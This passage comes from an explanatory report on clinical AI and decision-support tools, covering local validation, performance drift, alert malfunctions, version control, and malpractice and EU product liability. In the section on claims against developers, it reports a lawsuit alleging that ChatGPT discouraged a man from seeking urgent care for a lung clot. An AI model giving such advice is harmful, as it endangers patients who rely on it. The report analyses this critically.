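The strongest objection is that a trial tests decision-support software together with the training, the interface and the people using it, so a hospital that buys only the software gets only part of what was tested. In the first month of Korom and colleagues' study, clinicians with AI Consult made about 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and showed them how often they left serious alerts unresolved. Over the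 next seven weeks, with the same language model, the reduction was 13%.

Supporters of the analogy can reply that drugs have some of these problems too. Patients forget tablets, and the right dose of warfarin varies so much with diet, genes and other medicines that patients need regular blood tests. Physicians still rely on trials when deciding whether to prescribe warfarin, and use the blood tests to set the dose. Treating software the same way would mean using trials to decide whether to buy it, and local tests to set the threshold and decide whether to keep using it.

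Even then, knowing how a tool works makes the tests better. Unless a hospital knew that antibiotic orders were an input to version 1, it had no particular reason to check how they affected the alerts. With that knowledge, it could have counted only the alerts that came before the first antibiotic, and might have found the problem within weeks of installing the tool.

### What a small hospital can afford

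Many hospitals do not test their tools. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have done so.

A small hospital's first problem is that it has too few patients to measure a tool's accuracy precisely. Suppose it admits 3,000 people a year, 3% of whom develop sepsis, and runs a sepsis tool silently for three months. The hospital will see about 22 cases. If the tool catches 13 of them, its measured sensitivity is 59%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 77%, which is too wide to tell a good tool from a poor one.

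Checking the alerts takes much less work than finding the cases the tool missed. If 15% of the flagged patients have sepsis, the tool will flag about 74 patients without sepsis along with the 13 who have it. At ten minutes a chart, a nurse or pharmacist could review all 87 in under 15 hours. The hospital would then know roughly how many alerts to expect and how many would be false, and could decide whether its staff could cope with them. The missed cases are scattered among more than 600 patients whom the tool did not flag, though searching for patients with a discharge diagnosis of sepsis would find some of them.

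Small hospitals could also share the work. In the study of version 2, each health system analysed its own data by the same method and shared only the results, so no patient records left the site. Ten small hospitals pooling results this way for three months would have about 220 cases, which would narrow the confidence interval for sensitivity to 52–65%. The tool could still work badly at one hospital without changing the combined figure much, but a large difference would probably show up in the number of alerts. The developer could write the analysis once and supply it with the software, and ten buyers together could insist on this more effectively than one.

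None of these hospitals can run a randomised trial alone. They have to rely on trials run elsewhere, preferably at a hospital like their own, since results from a large teaching hospital may not apply to them. The software for a language-model assistant may cost very little. In the Kenyan trial, AI Consult's language model cost about four cents per patient. Staff time is the larger expense, both for testing the assistant on a few dozen of the clinic's own past cases and for the kind of coaching that Penda provided. A hospital that cannot spare anyone even to review alerts can use a published score such as the National Early Warning Score, which many other hospitals have tested.

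## Criteria that stay fixed while practice changes

A validation study tests a tool on the patients, codes and guidelines of one period. When these change, an accurate tool can become inaccurate even though nobody has edited it. This is one form of drift, a change in a tool's performance caused by changes in patients, practice, data or the underlying model.

### How a correct tool becomes wrong

The simplest failures involve drug codes. If the pharmacy system gives warfarin a new code, an interaction rule that relies on the old one no longer matches the drug. Changes in laboratory methods can cause similar trouble. For example, a hospital's new analyser might report white blood cell counts 10% higher than the old one did. A patient whose count would have been reported as 11,000 would then have a reported count of 12,100, which adds a point to a sepsis score with a threshold of 12,000.

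Medical opinion changes too. In 2016 an international task force redefined sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection. A score fitted to the older definition still predicts sepsis as it was defined before then.

Changes in patient mix are harder to see. Suppose a developer fitted a sepsis model in hospitals where 10% of patients had sepsis, and a hospital now uses it on wards where only 4% do, because it has begun admitting more people for routine surgery. If sepsis otherwise looks the same, each patient's true odds are lower than the model's by a constant factor:

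true odds = model's odds × (0.04/0.96) ÷ (0.10/0.90) = model's odds × 0.375.

A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has predicted odds of 0.25, but her true odds are about 0.094, a risk of 8.6%. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would not detect the error. But if its committee chose a threshold of 20% because it considered a missed case four times as bad as a false alert, the tool now sends alerts as if a missed case were almost 11 times as bad.

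A tool can also change the data its developer later uses to update it. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of vital signs would develop organ failure without early treatment. The tool flags all 100, physicians treat them, and only 10 develop it. If the developer refits the formula to these records, the pattern appears to carry a 10% risk instead of 40%. If the alert threshold is 20%, the tool stops flagging these patients, and physicians lose the prompt that had kept the risk low. Fitting the formula only to records from before the alerts began avoids this, but those records become less representative every year.

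### The thyroid reminder at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, can make the thyroid gland underactive or, less often, overactive. Brigham and Women's Hospital therefore wanted patients on the drug to have a thyroid blood test every year. Its medical records software showed a reminder if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

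*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a reminder rule that nobody updated when the software's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009. Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, when he was demonstrating the software and the reminder failed to appear for test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital corrected the rule the next day, more than three years after the code changed.

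The reminder had never stopped completely. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so the rule still worked for them. New patients had the new code, but they did not qualify for a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no effect at first. The number of reminders then fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started it. The reminder appeared 23,519 times during the fault. The researchers estimated from the pattern before and after that it should have appeared 33,293 times, so 29% of reminders were missing. The number of patients affected was smaller than the number of missing reminders, because one patient could trigger several. The researchers do not report how many patients went without a test.

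Physicians were unlikely to notice the missing reminders. A physician can recognize a wrong alert by comparing it with the patient, but she notices a missing reminder only if she remembers on her own that it was due, in which case she hardly needs it. Physicians at the Brigham also still saw the reminder for their long-standing patients, so it appeared to be working.

The discovery led the team to plot the daily count of each of the hospital's 201 active alerts. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires, had failed for 850 days. Someone had apparently added conditions for sex and smoking to the rule by accident, without specifying which values should match. The software treated both conditions as false, so no child qualified, and about 177,000 reminders never appeared.

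Clinicians reported false alerts much sooner. During one software upgrade, programmers tidied some code, thinking this would change nothing. The edit produced about 859,000 extra alerts, and the chart of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions, including one for a mammogram. Users complained immediately, and the hospital fixed the problem within days.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 physicians who manage information systems at American health organisations. All but two had experienced malfunctions. Twenty-four had learned of them from users, and only six from reviewing data on how the alerts performed. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but organisations that rely mainly on users' complaints probably undercount missing alerts.

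Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar faults across organisations and record systems, not only in one hospital's home-made software. Some followed code updates and upgrades. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine malfunctions involving the route by which patients take a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which little of the drug reaches the bloodstream, such as eye drops.

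### Finding faulty alerts among 51 million events

Large hospitals have too many alerts for anyone to investigate each one. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to narrow the search at Mayo Clinic, whose hospitals recorded 51,132,636 alert events from January to June 2023. About 93% of these were passive or never appeared on a screen, and the other 3.7 million interrupted someone.

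The team excluded drug interaction and allergy warnings, then sorted the remaining interruptive alerts by how often staff overrode them. It also looked for alerts whose frequency had at least doubled or halved, and for differences between hospitals, departments and professions. A panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff then reviewed the worst alerts in a single session. When the panel could not explain an alert, the team interviewed people who knew how it worked and people who received it.

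Eleven of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the eleven had been steady throughout the six months, and the other three had risen sharply. The panel attributed four of the steady eight to regulatory requirements, which a hospital can't simply drop.

One of the three alerts warned staff that a patient was not under the right precautions for an infection. It surged in April 2023, around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no errors in the alert's logic or changes to it, so the new policy was the most likely trigger. Most of the overrides came from one site, where many nurses were new and thought that checking precautions was the infection-control team's job. The alert's designers had meant it for that team. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing it only to infection-control staff, without interrupting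 them, but they give no figures from after a redesign.

Mayo's method finds annoying alerts efficiently, but it would probably have missed the Brigham's thyroid reminder. Ranking alerts by overrides puts rarely shown ones near the bottom, and a search for sudden changes misses an alert that appears less and less often over three years. To find such faults, a hospital can compare each reminder with the number of patients who qualify for it. If 400 patients have taken amiodarone for over a year and 100 of them have had no recent thyroid test, about 100 patients should be triggering reminders. The hospital can also keep a few fictitious patients for every rule and check, after each code change or upgrade, that the right ones still trigger it. Wright and colleagues recommend this kind of retesting for existing rules, including those nobody meant to change.

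### Superseded guidelines and retracted papers

Language-model assistants can give advice that was correct when published but is now outdated. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used software to find 721 differences between newer and older versions of clinical guidelines and turned each into a multiple-choice question. Each question had one option that matched the newer version, one that matched the older version, two that were plausible but wrong, and "I don't know".

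GPT-5 chose the newer advice 71% of the time and the older advice 15% of the time, so about one in six of the answers that matched either version was out of date. Some smaller models chose the older advice about a quarter of the time. All the models did worse on more recent guidelines, but accuracy fell gradually instead of dropping at the point where a model's training data ended. The researchers suggest that new guidelines appear less often in the training data because fewer papers have discussed them. A new guideline can therefore be in the data and still affect the answer less than the one it replaced.

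Giving models search tools helped only partly, with results ranging from 3% worse to 14% better. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and language models wrote the questions, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. The test may also have been easier than practice in one respect, because its questions named the guideline's year, which physicians seldom do. A physician can protect herself by checking the date of the cited guideline and whether the same organisation has issued a newer one.

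Journals retract papers when they find serious errors or misconduct, but the original text often remains in circulation. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, contained about 48% of the 18,553 retracted health and biology papers searched for. For 79% of a sample of 145 retracted papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A model trained only on that collection would therefore have no information about most of the retractions, though this does not prove that models repeat the papers' claims.

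An assistant that searches the literature could check whether each paper has been retracted before using it. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, marked 392 of 397 retracted papers as retracted in the same study, so a lookup would catch nearly all of them but miss later papers that rely on retracted work. Of 400 retracted papers, 212 were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction, though some of those works may have cited the paper to criticize it.

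Asking a model whether an article has been retracted is less dependable than looking it up. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports a test in which models given the full text of sound articles wrongly called them retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 answers, though one of those answers included an invented retraction notice. Three other articles in the set had been retracted, and the models correctly called them retracted in eight of nine answers. But the titles of those three began with "RETRACTED:", so the result is not evidence that a model can recognise a retracted paper without the label. Public assistants sometimes include retracted trials in their answers without a warning.

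### When the developer changes the model

A hospital can also keep its own settings the same while the developer changes the software. Suppose an assistant answers 900 of a hospital's 1,000 test questions correctly, and the developer replaces its language model with one that answers 920 correctly. The new model may have corrected 60 old errors and made 40 new ones. Physicians who had learned where the old version tended to err would not know where to expect the new errors, particularly if the developer did not announce the change.

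The hospital can detect such changes by asking the tool the same questions every month. It should ask each question several times, because a language model's answers can vary even without an update. *From principles to practice* (Ko, 2026) lists drift, thresholds and alert burden among the main controls for predictive tools, and version management and traceable sources among those for generative tools.

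#### Version records

A version record lists each change to a tool, with its date, the old and new settings, the reason, the person who approved it and the test results. The Brigham's experience with the lead reminder is a good reason to create these records automatically. Staff were supposed to log every edit by hand, but their log showed no change to that rule since 2006. The automatic log did not work properly, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

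*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that hospitals keep their own record of the version in use, separate from the developer's. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* also recommends that the patient's chart show which version produced an output that affected care. For Mr. Hale, the entry might read "sepsis score 68, version 2.3, threshold 60". If the developer later found a fault in version 2.3, the hospital could identify every patient whose care it might have affected. An assistant's record would need to list the language model, the standing instructions and the date of its last literature update.

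#### Predetermined change control plans

Normally, a developer that makes a significant change to a medical device needs FDA to review it again. Repeating this for every update would be slow, and developers might leave an outdated model in place to avoid it. In December 2022, Congress allowed FDA to approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's guidance on AI devices divides the plan into three parts, which for an invented sepsis tool might look like this:

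| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The developer will refit the formula once a year, with the same inputs and for the same patients. |
| Modification protocol | It will test each new version on 5,000 recent hospital stays and release it only if sensitivity is at least 75% and PPV has not fallen, overall and in patients over 70. |
| Impact assessment | The new version may produce more false alerts in some hospitals, so the developer will compare alert counts before and after the update. |

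If FDA approves the plan, the developer can make these updates without a new submission. Extending the tool to children would fall outside the plan and normally need a separate review. FDA also advises developers to tell users what has changed.

The plans are a sensible compromise, but they leave large gaps. They cover only software that FDA regulates as a device, so the developer of an exempt tool can change it without a plan. They also permit updates without requiring them, so a developer with an approved plan can still let a model go out of date. And a version that passes the developer's tests may perform worse at a particular hospital, so *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals be able to suspend an update or return to the previous version. This requires a contract that guarantees notice of updates and continued access to the old version.

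### How much oversight continues after launch

Reports in November 2026 suggested that clinicians usually lose their formal role once a tool is in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool. The article does not give the review's title or authors, which makes the claim hard to check. Its headline also overstates the finding, because a study may end soon after launch or leave out oversight that exists. Even if none of the 12 projects had a mechanism, the share of similar projects that have one could be as high as about a quarter.

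*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence that little research exists. The researchers searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 relevant studies of clinical AI after development, and only some of these concerned tools in live use. Much of the evidence came from radiology and from wealthy countries. The review excluded hospitals' internal reports, so it can't show how many hospitals monitor their tools without publishing the results. It found that monitoring was more useful when hospitals had linked it to a way of correcting problems.

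Researchers have not settled what should prompt a correction. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists this as a question for future studies, along with how to check accuracy when outcomes are late or rare. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* proposes suspending a tool when required inputs are unavailable or its performance falls outside preset limits. The first condition is easy to automate, and missing inputs, like sudden changes in alert counts, show up within a day. The second depends on how quickly the hospital learns its patients' outcomes, and it may need months of them to detect a fall in sensitivity.

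American hospitals will soon have less help with this work, because HTI-5 ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

### Who may change a criterion

Different changes need different decision-makers and different evidence. One reasonable arrangement, which follows the published recommendations but which nobody has tested as a whole, would be:

| Change | Who decides | Evidence needed first |
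|---|---|---|
| Drug or test code in a rule | The analyst responsible for the rule, after a second analyst tests it | Fictitious patients who should and should not trigger the alert |
| Alert threshold | Hospital committee | Local counts of true alerts, false alerts and missed cases at both thresholds |
| Suppression rule | Hospital committee, including a pharmacist for drug alerts | Review of charts for the alerts it would hide |
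| Inputs, predicted outcome or formula | Developer, with the hospital approving installation | Both versions' results on the hospital's recent patients |
| Language model, sources or standing instructions | Developer, with the hospital approving the update if its contract allows | Both versions' answers to the same questions, with physicians reviewing those that differ |

Each tool also needs a named clinician who remains responsible for it after launch. At Mayo, Al Wahsh and colleagues found that it was unclear who on the clinical side had this job. At the Brigham, clinicians often knew about malfunctions that the hospital's safety leaders and software developers had not heard of.

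Suppose Mr. Hale's physician objects that his sepsis score didn't account for a fall in blood pressure of almost 50 points. She clicks "report a problem" on the banner and writes one sentence. The software attaches the score, the version and the inputs, and sends the report to the clinician responsible for the tool. To find out whether Mr. Hale is an exception or part of a pattern, the clinician first reviews the past year's sepsis cases and finds that the tool missed 12 of 20 patients whose blood pressure is usually high, but only 25 of the other 100.

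The hospital can't change the 24-hour window itself, so the committee sends these figures to the developer and asks for a version that uses older readings. In the meantime, it warns physicians that a low score is unreliable for patients with high blood pressure. The responsible clinician then tells Mr. Hale's physician what happened, because a physician who never hears back may not bother to report the next problem. For a fault that could cause serious harm, such as a wrong dose, the responsible clinician should be able to switch the tool off the same day, without waiting for the committee to meet.

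The number of objections is a poor guide to which criteria need changing. Few objections will be about alerts that failed to appear, so a committee that acted only on objections would keep raising the alert threshold. The committee should instead treat each objection as a reason to examine the data, and review a sample of unflagged patients even when nobody has objected.

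## Who answers for an error

Suppose no one had found the fault in Mr. Hale's sepsis score until after another patient died. That patient's family would ask who was responsible, which could mean any of four things. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew and could have done. Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation. Professional discipline is a licensing board's power to reprimand a clinician or restrict her right to practise. The duty to explain is an obligation to tell the patient or family what happened and why.

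| | Physician | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | For what she knew or should have noticed | For choosing the tool, its settings and the staffing | For the design, the testing and anything it concealed |
| Legal liability | For malpractice | For its employees' negligence and its own | For a defective product or negligence, if a court allows the claim |
| Professional discipline | Yes | No, though regulators and accreditors can penalise it | No, though regulators can act against a device maker |
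| Duty to explain | To the patient | To the patient, after investigating | Usually to customers and regulators |

Blame for an error, the duty to pay for it, and the duty to explain it can fall on different parties. A physician who reasonably relied on a faulty score may deserve no blame and owe no money, but she still has to talk to the family. If the developer is the only one who knows why the score was low, the physician can't tell them much.

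### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

An American patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the physician owed a duty of care, gave care below the accepted standard, and injured the patient as a result. The standard is traditionally what a reasonable physician in the same specialty would do in similar circumstances. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) considers how this applies to a physician who receives AI advice. Liability depends on whether the advice is right, whether the physician follows it, and whether it matches usual care.

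| What happened | Advice matches usual care | Advice departs from usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | No injury, so no liability | No injury, so no liability |
| Wrong advice, rejected | No injury, so no liability | No injury, so no liability |
| Wrong advice, followed | Injury, but no liability | Injury and liability |
| Right advice, rejected | Injury and liability | Injury, but no liability |

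In both cases where the physician is liable, she departed from the usual treatment. The law protects her if she gives the usual treatment, even when the software correctly warned against it. MedTech Dive notes that this gives physicians an incentive to use AI only to confirm their decisions. A physician who did that would lose the software's benefit for the patients whom the usual treatment doesn't suit.

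Price and colleagues expected the law to change in stages as AI became accepted. According to HealthExec, they thought courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual care well before holding physicians liable for rejecting its advice. Physicians who followed unusual advice that turned out to be wrong would therefore gain protection before those who rejected unusual advice that turned out to be right lost it.

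Most specialties are probably still early in this change. Most American physicians now use AI at work, but few use it to help with diagnosis, so a physician who diagnoses without it is hardly departing from custom.

The standard of care is also moving away from customary practice. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello cites the 2024 Restatement of medical malpractice law, a summary that courts can choose to follow. It defines the standard as the care the profession regards as competent, which may be better than what most physicians provide. Under that definition, a physician who signed AI recommendations without reading them could not defend herself by showing that her colleagues did the same. A court could also decide that competent care includes using a well-tested tool that most physicians do not yet use.

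### How mock jurors assign blame

Jurors do not necessarily reason as the table predicts. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) based an experiment with American adults on the framework. Each participant read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or five times that dose. The physician either followed or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

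Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Physician's decision | Americans, 2020 (1,356) | Americans, 2023 (1,202) | German public (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
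|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed usual advice | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Followed unusual advice | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Rejected unusual advice | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Rejected usual advice | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

The patient was always harmed, so physicians had either followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Participants judged physicians most harshly for rejecting advice to give the usual dose. But giving the usual dose did not fully protect physicians who had rejected the tool's advice to depart from it. In 2020, American participants rated this decision lower than following the unusual advice, which is the opposite of what the traditional standard implies. The later samples showed no clear difference between the two decisions.

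The American results don't support Tobia and colleagues' prediction that the legal incentive to follow AI would strengthen as its use became more common. For usual advice, the gap between following and rejecting it shrank from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. The second team changed the wording of the question slightly and excluded nearly half of its American participants, so the smaller gap may not reflect a real change in attitudes.

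The radiology study that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 asked for something closer to a verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes its design. More than 1,300 members of the public considered two invented lawsuits, one over a brain bleed that a radiologist had missed and one over an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had AI, what it found, and whether the jurors learned its error rate. The results for the brain bleed included these:

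| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI. | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed. | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often scans it cleared were abnormal. | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed. | 73% |

In the chest case, where the patient died of lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient when AI had found the abnormality (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

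Disagreeing with a tool that turned out to be right added about 17 percentage points to the radiologist's risk of losing the brain-bleed case, compared with having no tool. Agreeing with a tool that was wrong lowered the risk by about six points. With roughly 260 people in each group, the increase is clear, but the decrease could easily be chance. The wrong tool clearly helped her only when jurors knew how often it erred. Jurors who knew the error rate were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the tool. Disclosing error rates is therefore useful in court, whether or not physicians read them at the bedside. Now that HTI-5 has ended the requirement for model cards, a hospital may need a contract to obtain those figures.

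The way a hospital organises the work can also affect how jurors judge an error. In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, AI again flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist dismissed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she had also read it beforehand. The mistake and the patient's brain damage were the same in both cases. In Everett's trial, however, clinicians who formed an opinion before seeing the AI's advice were not clearly more accurate. Double reading could therefore reduce a hospital's legal risk without making its patients safer.

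None of these participants heard opposing experts or argued with other jurors, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. The comparisons are more reliable because the researchers assigned the versions at random. They also matter for cases that settle, since lawyers negotiate according to what they think a jury would do.

### Blame for following and for rejecting

A physician can be accused of trusting an AI tool too much if she follows its wrong advice, or too little if she rejects its right advice. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Christopher Myers, a professor at the university's business school, calls this burden "almost superhuman". The physician has to know when to trust the software, often without the information she needs to decide.

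In principle, a physician who carefully weighs an AI recommendation and gets it wrong should win her case whether she followed it or overrode it, because the legal standard is whether her decision was reasonable, not whether it was right. But jurors already know the outcome. When they read that the AI correctly flagged a bleed that the physician dismissed, they may forget that it was one of many flags that day, most of them false.

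This can change how radiologists practise. Suppose AI flags 100 scans and five show a real bleed. A careful radiologist would dismiss 80 of the 95 false alarms and one of the real bleeds. If she fears a lawsuit over a missed bleed, she may order follow-up tests for all 81 patients whose alerts she would otherwise dismiss. That might be the right policy for a condition as dangerous as a brain bleed, but she would have chosen it to protect herself. Bernstein expects more of this defensive medicine, with its costs and anxiety for patients.

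Physicians can also overestimate the legal danger. Mello points out that few negligent injuries lead to a claim and that there is little evidence so far of claims about software. A lack of support may be the more immediate problem. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They found that the interviewees largely left accountability to institutions, while the clinicians reported little legal or organisational help in dealing with errors. One of Myers's co-authors said in Texas McCombs' *Doctors Need Better Guidance on AI* that hospital administrators should track which AI advice proved useful and teach physicians how far to rely on it. A radiologist who knew that 95 of 100 flags were false could justify dismissing a flag much better than one who had only her own impression.

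### What American law allows

#### Claims against developers

Few courts have considered injuries caused by medical AI. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, searched 803 court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, including some outside health care. Patients who sue a developer face several obstacles:

- A court may not consider software a product, since product liability grew up around physical objects. In one non-medical case, the court dismissed the claim partly because it doubted that an algorithm was a product.
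- Federal law blocks some claims in state courts over devices that FDA has already reviewed.
- Most states require the patient to show that a safer design was available and that the developer could have foreseen the injury.
- The patient has to identify a specific defect. Showing that the software gave a wrong answer isn't enough.

A family would find it very hard to meet the last requirement from the medical chart. The chart would show that no sepsis alert appeared, but not that a 24-hour window had removed the readings that mattered. The two sides in a lawsuit can demand documents from each other, but a lawyer first has to think the case is worth bringing.

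Patients sometimes get past these obstacles. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a drug-management product's faulty screen led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. It probably helped that a confusing screen is a defect anyone can see and describe. Hospitals can also be liable for poor maintenance. In another case, patients accused a hospital of harming them by failing to update the software in a surgical microscope.

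The Alabama case *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023) is closer to decision support. Physicians followed heart-screening software that classified a young adult as "normal", despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The patient died weeks later. The court let the family go to trial on the claim that the physicians should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence left final decisions to physicians.

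Claims against physicians can also fail. If a tool works well for most patients but badly for a few, it is hard to prove that a physician should have known its output was unreliable for a particular patient. The family may be unable to show either what was wrong with the software or why the physician was unreasonable to trust it, and so receive no compensation from anyone.

In a July 2026 lawsuit, Scott Winters of Florida alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in the lung, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). The case raises fewer questions about physicians because none stood between the software and Winters. Unlike HeartWise, OpenAI cannot point to a physician who made the final decision. If the court rules on whether ChatGPT is a product, the ruling could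 still affect clinical assistants. The law firm HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on duty, causation or how to divide liability for clinical tools.

#### Contracts

Contracts can move the cost of an error from one party to another. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses. If a patient wins $2 million from a hospital and the developer has promised to cover the hospital's losses from faulty output, the developer pays. If the hospital has instead promised to cover the developer's losses, the hospital pays even when the patient sues the developer.

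Mello and Guha advise hospitals to make developers pay for output errors and to cover the cost of misuse and poor installation themselves. In 2024 they thought hospitals could insist on this because so many developers were competing for their business. Negotiations with the largest AI companies look harder. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes "a standoff" between health systems and those companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, also reports his view that providers remain the liable party in most states. Individual clinicians have less power to negotiate than hospitals. An opinion article on KevinMD (2026) objects to terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence.

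The American Medical Association wants the law to limit such terms. Its October 2026 framework would divide responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and it targets developers' indemnity clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In November the association asked for legislation to protect physicians who use AI as intended, and to make developers carry insurance and disclose their products' limits. Bettelheim (2026) adds in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the association wants hospitals and others to answer for the errors of any tool they require physicians to use. These are requests from a group whose members would benefit.

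#### State laws on clinician review

Several states require a person to review what AI produces. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a physician or another qualified professional, not AI alone, make any decision that care is medically unnecessary. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and licensed therapists there must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts.

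These laws keep a clinician in charge by giving her another duty. A Texas physician who signs an AI-written record without reading it now risks discipline as well as a lawsuit, but the laws don't guarantee her the time to read it.

Anderson says that Utah is considering shared liability, and Doctronic, the company testing AI prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance. Insurance matters to patients because a right to sue a small company is worth little if the company can't pay.

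### The European Union's revised product rules

European law makes it easier for a patient to sue the developer. The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules still govern earlier ones.

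A patient who sues under the directive doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. He has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. Several provisions deal with the obstacles that American patients face:

- If the patient has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
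- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal role, provided the patient shows that it is likely.
- The developer can be liable for a defect that an update introduced, or that a missing safety update left in place.
- A developer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.
- A developer doesn't owe the patient less because someone else, such as a physician, also made a mistake.

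Under the last two provisions, the licence in the HeartWise case would not have protected the developer from a product-liability claim. The physicians could still have been liable under national malpractice law.

The directive leaves open when a missed case makes a sepsis score defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect the score to catch every case. Language-model assistants raise another problem because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that an assistant's answer is also just information. That argument may fail because, unlike a newspaper column, the software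 reads a patient's chart and generates a recommendation.

A directive takes effect through national laws, so patients in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the new rights. Germany is meeting the deadline. Hesse (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the country's new law starts on 9 December, explicitly covers software and AI for the first time, and can make manufacturers liable for missing security updates.

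The EU has no comparable common rules for claims based on negligence. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for such rules again in October, while the centre-right said that the AI Act was enough. But the Act doesn't give injured patients a right to compensation.

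### Should responsibility follow control?

The law determines who can be made to pay for an error, but not who ought to. One answer is that whoever set a design criterion, and could have tested or disclosed it, should answer for the harm it causes. The argument is that it is unfair to blame people for something they could not have known or changed, and that making a physician pay for a faulty formula gives the developer no reason to correct it. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the American Medical Association's similar view that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology is outside their control.

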